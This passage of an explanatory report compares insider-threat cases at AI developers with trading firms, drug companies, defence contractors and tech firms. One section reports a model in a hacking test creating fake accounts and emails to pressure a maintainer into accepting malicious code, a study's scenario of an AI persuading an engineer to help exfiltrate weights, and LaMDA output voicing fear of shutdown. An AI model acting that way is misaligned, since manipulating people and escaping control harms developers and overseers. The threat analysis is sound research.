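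Divided national loyalties were a common motive among the recent American spies in Herbig's study, but the study mostly covers people with access to government secrets. There is much less evidence of this motive at AI developers. The espionage verdicts against Ding did not stand, and prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with spying for anyone.

**Attachment to a model.** In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He published edited conversations in which LaMDA's output described a fear of being switched off, and he tried to get it a lawyer. Google said his claims were unfounded and dismissed him for breaking its rules on employment and data security. He did not take LaMDA's weights, but he knowingly revealed confidential material. He therefore fits the definition of a malicious insider used here, although he thought he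 was protecting someone.

Many people outside the companies have become attached to models too. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. An employee who felt the same way and had access to the weights could try to keep a copy. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which gives staff who believe the promise one less reason to copy them.

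### Could an AI model recruit an insider?

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes five scenarios in which an AI system manipulates someone at a developer into weakening control over AI. In one, the system persuades a lead security engineer to help take model weights out of the company. The engineer would be an unwitting insider if deceived about what was happening, and a malicious one if persuaded to help knowingly.

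They calculate risk by multiplying how often a dangerous decision arises, the chance that it goes wrong, and the harm that follows. An AI system can cause a bad decision through persuasion only if the person discusses the decision with it, it tries to manipulate them, and the attempt works. Suppose security engineers discuss 1,000 such decisions with a model each year, the model tries to manipulate them in 1%, and 5% of those attempts succeed. Manipulation would then cause an average of one bad decision every two years. If a second person had to approve each decision and caught 90% of the bad ones, the average would fall to one every 20 years. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

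Levy and colleagues surveyed eight experts, most of whom considered persuasion one of their top concerns about misaligned AI. The median expert rated four of the five scenarios "realistic" or "very realistic". But the experts disagreed so widely about which was riskiest that almost every scenario received every possible rank from at least one expert. Those with low estimates tended to stress obstacles, such as monitoring that might catch the attempt, while those with high estimates tended to assume that the system had overcome them. Because the experts were partly answering different questions, the survey provides little evidence about how likely any scenario is.

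Models have tried to manipulate people. During a hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts and sent emails to press the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. People noticed, and the attempt failed. The maintainer was a stranger with no reason to trust the accounts, whereas a security engineer may have relied on the same model every day for months. Lemoine went much further for LaMDA, a far weaker model, and there is no evidence that LaMDA was trying to recruit him.

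## AI developers compared with finance, pharmaceuticals, defence contractors and ordinary technology firms

Insiders in older industries face many of the same temptations as those at AI developers. Trading firms pay very well for people whose secrets can be copied onto a memory stick, and defence contractors were dealing with foreign intelligence services long before language models existed. Cases from these industries, and from drug companies and ordinary technology firms, show how much of the problem is new.

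### Finance: trading code and slow fraud

From 2007 to 2009, Sergey Aleynikov wrote code for Goldman Sachs's high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. He was earning about $400,000 a year when a start-up, Teza Technologies, offered him more than $1 million to build similar software from scratch. On his last day at Goldman, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of source code to a server in Germany. According to the law firm Willkie's summary, *Another Decision in Goldman Code Theft Case* (2018), he also put Goldman code in a repository that Teza used.

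Prosecutors needed nine years to secure a lasting conviction. A federal jury convicted Aleynikov in 2010, but an appeals court reversed the verdict in 2012, partly because it found that source code was not a physical thing under one of the two laws. Fox Business' *Appeals court upholds ex-Wall Street programmer's conviction* reports that he had already spent a year in prison. New York prosecutors then tried him under state law, and the state's highest court upheld his conviction in May 2018. K&L Gates' *FinTech Update* (2018) explains that the judges counted an electronic copy as a "tangible reproduction" of the code.

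Until Congress amended it in December 2012, the Economic Espionage Act covered only secrets connected with products made for commerce. It did not cover Goldman's trading software, because the bank never sold it. Under the old wording, an AI developer might have had the same problem with a training method that it used only internally.

A more recent dispute concerned knowledge more than files. Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood left the trading firm Jane Street in February 2024 for a rival, Millennium Management. The options strategy they had worked on in India reportedly made $1 billion in 2023 (Hedgeweek, *Jane Street and Millennium settle dispute over alleged trading strategy theft*). Jane Street sued in April 2024. The traders replied that the business relied on their experience and expertise, not secret algorithms. The judge refused to stop them using the strategy while the case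 continued (BNN Bloomberg, *Jane Street Avoids Disclosing Secrets to Millennium in Dispute*).

Jane Street claimed that the pair had cost it more than $150 million in profits in about two months, while Schadewald said they had made about $4 million for Millennium (Bloomberg News' *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024)). Both figures could be accurate, because a second firm making the same trades can move prices against the first and reduce the first firm's profits by more than it earns itself. The firms settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms (Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street-Millennium Trade Secrets Fight Ends in Settlement* (2024)), so neither figure was tested at trial.

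*The $1B Jane Street Clash Shows the High Stakes of Intangible Assets*, published by The Fashion Law, notes that Jane Street had chosen not to use non-compete agreements, which many other trading firms use to keep departing staff out of the market for months. Its lawsuit drew publicity that attracted India's markets regulator, which barred the firm from trading there in July 2025, as *Sebi unravels Jane Street's 'sinister' trades* describes. The regulator accused Jane Street of manipulating prices, which the firm denies, and lifted the ban later that month after the firm deposited about $567 million. Other companies with secrets to protect may conclude that it is safer not to sue.

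Most insider crime in finance is very different from these cases. CERT's *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) used US Secret Service files to examine 67 insider frauds, mostly at banks and other financial companies. On average, the fraud began more than five years after the person was hired and went on for almost 32 months before the victim noticed. About half of the insiders were managers, and very few had technical jobs. Audits were the most common means of detection, at 41%, and software is known to have helped detect the fraud in only 6% of cases.

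A fraudster has to keep altering records or taking payments, and each transaction gives an auditor another chance to notice. US bank regulators have long recommended that staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks away each year, because a concealed fraud is often discovered when somebody else does the work. Mandatory leave would not help against an engineer who copies a file once. Long service should not reassure an AI developer either. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so most of its staff have not yet worked there as long as the average fraudster in the study had worked before starting to steal.

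Cummings and colleagues collected 80 cases, 13 of them attacks by outsiders, and only one of the 80 was a theft of intellectual property. In that case, two employees, one unhappy with his pay and the other bored, downloaded every software module of their employer's most important application and joined a competitor. The employer became suspicious only after they had resigned.

### Pharmaceuticals: the GlaxoSmithKline research

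Yu Xue researched cancer drugs for GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in Pennsylvania. While she worked there, she and two associates founded Renopharma in Nanjing, with financial support from the Chinese government. She sent them GSK documents by email and on portable drives, according to the Department of Justice's *Former GlaxoSmithKline Scientist Pleads Guilty to Stealing Trade Secrets*.

*United States v. Xue* involved about 200 documents, according to the appeals court's opinion. Some described about twelve products in development, and others covered GSK's "platforms", its standard procedures for developing and manufacturing antibodies. The platforms are the closest equivalent to algorithmic insights, because Renopharma could have used them for its own drugs without copying any of GSK's.

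Xue's brother Gongda, a scientist at a Swiss institute affiliated with Novartis, exchanged confidential research with her. A jury convicted him in 2022. In the Department of Justice's *Swiss Scientist Convicted by Federal Jury of Conspiracy to Steal Trade Secrets*, prosecutors said Renopharma had tried to sell rebranded GSK products for billions of dollars and had projected that it could be worth $10 billion.

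The judge who sentenced Yu Xue found that Renopharma had not used GSK's trade secrets to raise money or develop competing drugs, and dismissed its financial projections as puffery. He put the intended loss at zero, although the government's expert had put it at more than $1 billion. Prosecutors had asked for ten years in prison for Xue and seven for her associate Tao Li, but Xue received eight months and Li received 59 days. Fierce Pharma's *GlaxoSmithKline gets no payday from high-profile trade-secrets theft case* reports that GSK also failed to recover nearly $400,000 in legal expenses.

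Someone who steals documents about a drug still has to run trials, satisfy regulators and build or hire a factory before selling it, a process that takes years and may fail. An expert witness for the defence testified that much of the stolen information was available in textbooks or in GSK's patent applications. The FBI arrested the group before Renopharma had sold anything, so the case can't show what the company would eventually have done with the research.

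The appeals court upheld the sentences. It agreed with an earlier ruling about Yihao Pu, who had taken trading algorithms from two firms. In both cases the judges held that the cost of developing a secret counts as the intended loss only if the thief meant to cause a loss of that size. A court sentencing someone who had copied model weights might therefore give little importance to the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on training.

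### Defence: Dongfan Chung and the clearance rules

Dongfan Chung, an engineer with a "secret" clearance, worked on the Space Shuttle for Rockwell and then Boeing. By 1979, Chinese aviation officials were sending him lists of information they wanted. He gave lectures in China, met officials there and sent them engineering manuals, including 24 on the B-1 bomber. In 2006 agents found more than 250,000 pages of company documents in and under his house, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing Engineer Convicted of Economic Espionage* (2009). A judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison (Los Angeles Times, *Chinese-born engineer gets 15 years in spying for China*).

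Investigators found Chung while investigating another engineer, Chi Mak. Chung had retired in 2002 and returned the next year as a contractor. Hoarding as many documents as he did now takes much less effort. At three kilobytes a page, the text of his roughly 250,000 pages would take up about 750 megabytes, although engineering drawings would add to that.

The rules for contractors are considerably stricter today. A US company that handles classified information must follow a federal rule, part of which appears in eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*. The company must appoint a senior official to run an insider threat programme, which gathers information about possible threats and reports it to the government. It must inspect its own security at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify the inspection in writing. Government reviewers also visit, sometimes unannounced, and a company that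 refuses to take part loses its eligibility for classified work.

Before staff can see classified material, the government must investigate them and decide that they are eligible. Once cleared, they must report foreign travel and foreign contacts under the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020). *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*, guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that the company must also monitor what users do on classified systems. If these rules had been in force during Chung's career, he would at least have had to report his trips to China or break the rules by not reporting them.

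Vetting does not stop every insider. Peter Williams, the defence contractor's manager who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, stole eight components over three years. His written contracts with the broker provided for an initial payment and further payments for technical support, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. TechCrunch reported that his employer put him in charge of investigating a leak of its tools. A developer needs someone outside the usual chain of command who can investigate senior staff, because an insider programme that reports to the thief will not catch him.

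### Ordinary technology: Anthony Levandowski and Waymo

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files, including designs for lidar, the laser sensors that measure distances around the car. He resigned in January 2016 and co-founded Otto, a self-driving lorry company, which Uber agreed to buy that August for a reported $680 million.

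Waymo has said it grew suspicious after a supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee into an email containing a drawing of Uber's lidar circuit board. It sued Uber in February 2017. A year later Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million, but said it did not believe it had received any of Waymo's trade secrets. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one internal document, which tracked the project's progress, and in August 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him five months later, before he had begun serving the sentence.

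Google had paid Levandowski about $120 million in bonuses for his work on the project, so wealth did not deter him. An arbitration panel later ordered him to pay Google $179 million in a related dispute about recruiting its staff, and he filed for bankruptcy. A departing employee can therefore lose money already received, which the simple bribery model above leaves out. But the order came only after years of litigation, and the threat of one would do little to deter someone who had moved abroad.

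Ding was also working for Google when he began uploading files in 2022, and the company again learned of the main theft with outside help. Both men used access their jobs gave them and wanted a business of their own. These cases suggest that AI developers are most likely to encounter a kind of thief that ordinary technology firms already know well.

### The sectors compared

The table compares the sectors on seven points. The judgements are based on the cases above and on general features of each industry, and individual companies vary a good deal.

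| | Trading firms | Drug companies | Defence contractors | Ordinary technology firms | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is worth taking | Code and strategies, which earn money directly | Research and manufacturing methods, which save years of work | Weapon designs and hacking tools, which give a military advantage | Source code and product designs, which shorten development | Weights, which are a finished model, and insights, which improve future ones |
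| Ease of copying | High, because code is small and people remember strategies | High for documents, lower for laboratory skill | Lower on classified networks, high elsewhere | High, because engineers handle the files daily | Very high for insights, lower for weights, which are large and restricted |
| Does one copy do the whole damage? | Nearly, if the rival already has fast trading systems | Rarely, because trials and approval come afterwards | Yes for a hacking tool, no for an aircraft that needs a factory | Sometimes, but hardware still has to be built | Nearly for weights, given enough chips, but an insight needs engineers too |
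| Who wants it | Rivals, because they can trade on it | Rivals and start-ups, some with state support | Mainly states, because few others can use it | Rivals and founders, because they sell similar products | Rivals, founders and states, because the technology has commercial and military uses |
| Staff with access | Few for each strategy, because firms divide teams | Project teams, because drug development needs many specialists | Cleared staff who need it for their work | Often most engineers, because they share code | Few for weights, much of the technical staff for insights |
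| Job changes | Frequent, but non-competes often cause a delay | Moderate, because projects last for years | Slower, because clearances and long programmes tie people down | Frequent, with few restrictions in California | Frequent, because rivals bid for the same researchers |
| Vetting and secrecy law | Checks for past dishonesty, meant to protect customers | Light for most research, strict for dangerous pathogens | Clearances, reporting and insider programmes for classified work | Trade-secret law and contracts | The same as ordinary technology firms, except on classified work |

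Brokers must fingerprint most of their staff, and US law generally bars people with convictions for dishonesty from working at insured banks. Aleynikov would have passed either check. These laws are meant to stop employees from stealing from customers, and they do little to predict whether a programmer will take code to a new job.

### Resemblances to trading firms and defence contractors

AI developers' algorithmic insights closely resemble financial firms' trading strategies. In both industries, a small improvement can be worth a great deal of money, and rivals can hire the well-paid people who understand it. The Jane Street dispute ended without a ruling on whether the traders had used a trade secret or only their own expertise.

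Trading firms can pay departing traders to stay out of the market for a year, which gives any secrets they know time to lose value. Californian AI developers mostly lack this defence. If an insight would give a rival an advantage for twelve months, a six-month delay removes about half of its value and a twelve-month delay nearly all of it. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain, where courts may enforce them. Such agreements also restrict researchers who have taken nothing, and they do not deter a spy who does not plan to join a competitor.

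Not all AI developers lose staff as often as stories about Meta's offers suggest, either. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. A developer that keeps its staff has fewer departures to review, but an employee who has been recruited as a spy and wants to keep spying has a strong reason to stay.

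Like defence contractors, AI developers hold secrets that states want. *AI Security Priorities*, which draws on more than 20 leaders and experts, concludes that private AI developers face threats from states that no company can handle alone. Governments help defence contractors with such threats by investigating their staff and giving them access to classified warnings. No US law requires an AI developer to vet its staff or run an insider programme simply because it holds the weights of a frontier model.

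Some AI developers do classified work for the US government, and the contractor rules apply to that work. According to the eCFR, those rules exclude even sensitive government material if it is unclassified, so they would not cover a company's own model weights. An engineer could hold a clearance for one project and face no government check before working on the company's most valuable model.

Extending clearances to everyone who works on frontier models would be difficult because the US government normally grants them only to citizens, and AI research depends heavily on people from elsewhere. The think tank MacroPolo found that, among leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had done their undergraduate studies in China and 37% in the United States. A citizenship rule would exclude many honest researchers, and some of them would take what they know to developers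 abroad.

US controls on dangerous pathogens and toxins are a better precedent. Anyone in the United States who wants access to certain of these materials must first pass an FBI security risk assessment, even at a private laboratory with no classified work. The requirement depends on the harm the material could do, regardless of who owns it. Congress could write a similar rule for the few people able to copy frontier model weights. A rule for insights would be much harder to write, because they change constantly and hundreds of people may know them.

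*AI Security Priorities* proposes vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, but its experts did not rate this among the ten most important measures. They ranked sharing threat intelligence second. Military investigators say they already help companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives complain that the exchange of information is often one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

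### Are AI developers a special case?

Ordinary technology firms also attract state interest, and semiconductor firms have faced it for years. In 2015 an executive left the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, for the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC. Former colleagues followed, and one took more than 900 confidential files. UMC was soon developing memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but in 2024 a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved that it took part in the theft.

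Chenguang Gong's case involved both a rival's job offer and a long interest in Chinese state funding. Gong joined a Californian company in January 2023 to manage the design of sensor chips that detect missile launches. Within four months he had copied more than 3,600 files to personal devices, over 1,800 of them after accepting a job at a competitor. An investigator who knew only about the files and the job offer would have taken him for an ordinary departing engineer. But he had also applied repeatedly to Chinese government talent programmes between about 2014 and 2022, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Prosecutors saw a long pattern of theft for China's benefit, but they did not claim in the announcement that the 2023 files went to China.

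States also pursue technology other than AI. According to a Second Circuit opinion, a jury convicted a GE engineer named Zheng of conspiring to commit economic espionage over turbine designs, and he received 24 months in prison. *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying* (Martin and Heijmans, 2026) reports that German prosecutors allege a married couple posing as interpreters and car-industry employees cultivated professors of computer science and aerospace as well as AI.

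Taiwan has gone further than the United States in treating commercial chip secrets as a security matter. A 2022 law set heavier penalties for stealing "national core key technologies", which include advanced chip manufacturing. In August 2025 prosecutors used it to charge three people who had worked at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. The alleged beneficiary was connected with a Japanese equipment supplier, so prosecutors were applying a law written with China in mind to an ordinary commercial dispute.

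Published research is another reason to doubt that AI secrets are exceptional. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length, but kept most of the method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, and described how it was trained. Someone who stole OpenAI's method on the day of release would have been ahead of the public for about four months. If that advantage were worth $20 million a month to a rival, it would total $80 million. At the same rate, a manufacturing secret that stayed exclusive for ten years would be worth $2.4 billion.

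Because AI secrets go out of date quickly, an employee who stays and keeps supplying the latest methods is more useful than an engineer who leaves with one set of files. Williams's broker paid for continuing support for much the same reason, since hacking tools stop working when software companies fix the flaws those tools exploit. A state planning for the long term should therefore prefer a recruited employee or a placed agent to a departing thief, even though departing thieves account for most known cases.

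Model weights are more unusual than insights because they are a finished product. Chip designs are of little use without a factory to make the chips, and a drug company's files can't treat patients until someone makes the drug. Hacking tools are the closest match, since they are easy to copy, states want them, and one leak can affect people worldwide. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. The next month the WannaCry attack, which used one of them, hit computers in about 150 countries. Nobody has publicly established whether an insider supplied the tools.

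When a hacking tool leaks, software companies can fix the flaw it exploits, which protects everyone who installs the update. An AI developer has no equivalent remedy for leaked weights. The harm declines as openly published models catch up, because a criminal gains little from a stolen model that is no better than a free one. Stealing a developer's newest model is therefore much more serious than stealing one it released two years ago.

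AI developers are unusual mainly because they combine features that other sectors have separately. States want their product, a thief could use it almost immediately, and the people who build it move between companies under employment rules designed for ordinary software. Chipmakers are similar, but their secrets are harder to use. Sellers of hacking tools are even more similar, but they usually work under government secrecy rules.

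### Why case counts are not rates

Counting known cases would make finance and defence look especially prone to insider threats, partly because firms in those sectors have to report them. US banks must report suspected crimes by their own staff whatever the amount, and cleared contractors must tell the government about insider threats they detect. An AI developer that dismisses someone for copying files usually has no such duty. *Greed Most Common Reason for Insider Crimes in Financial Services* (CU Times, 2004) suggests that even financial companies may keep a case quiet for fear of publicity or legal liability.

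CERT's case counts can mislead when used to compare industries. Cummings and colleagues place 11 of its 98 thefts of intellectual property (11%) in finance, while finance and insurance employed between 4% and 5% of American workers at the time. Financial staff were not necessarily more than twice as likely to steal secrets, because CERT worked closely with the Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, and trading firms own more secrets worth prosecuting over than most employers do.

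Results can vary with the sample even within one industry. Only 16% of the frauds in the 2012 study involved collusion, and the insider colluded with a colleague in just one case. In CERT's wider collection, insiders colluded with someone inside the organisation in nearly half of the fraud and intellectual property cases. Cummings and colleagues warn against generalising from their cases.

The number of people with access matters just as much. Suppose that one in 1,000 people with access to valuable secrets steals them each year. A defence industry with 100,000 such people would have 100 thefts a year, while a developer that let 75 people reach its weights would have one about every 13 years, even though the two workforces were equally honest.
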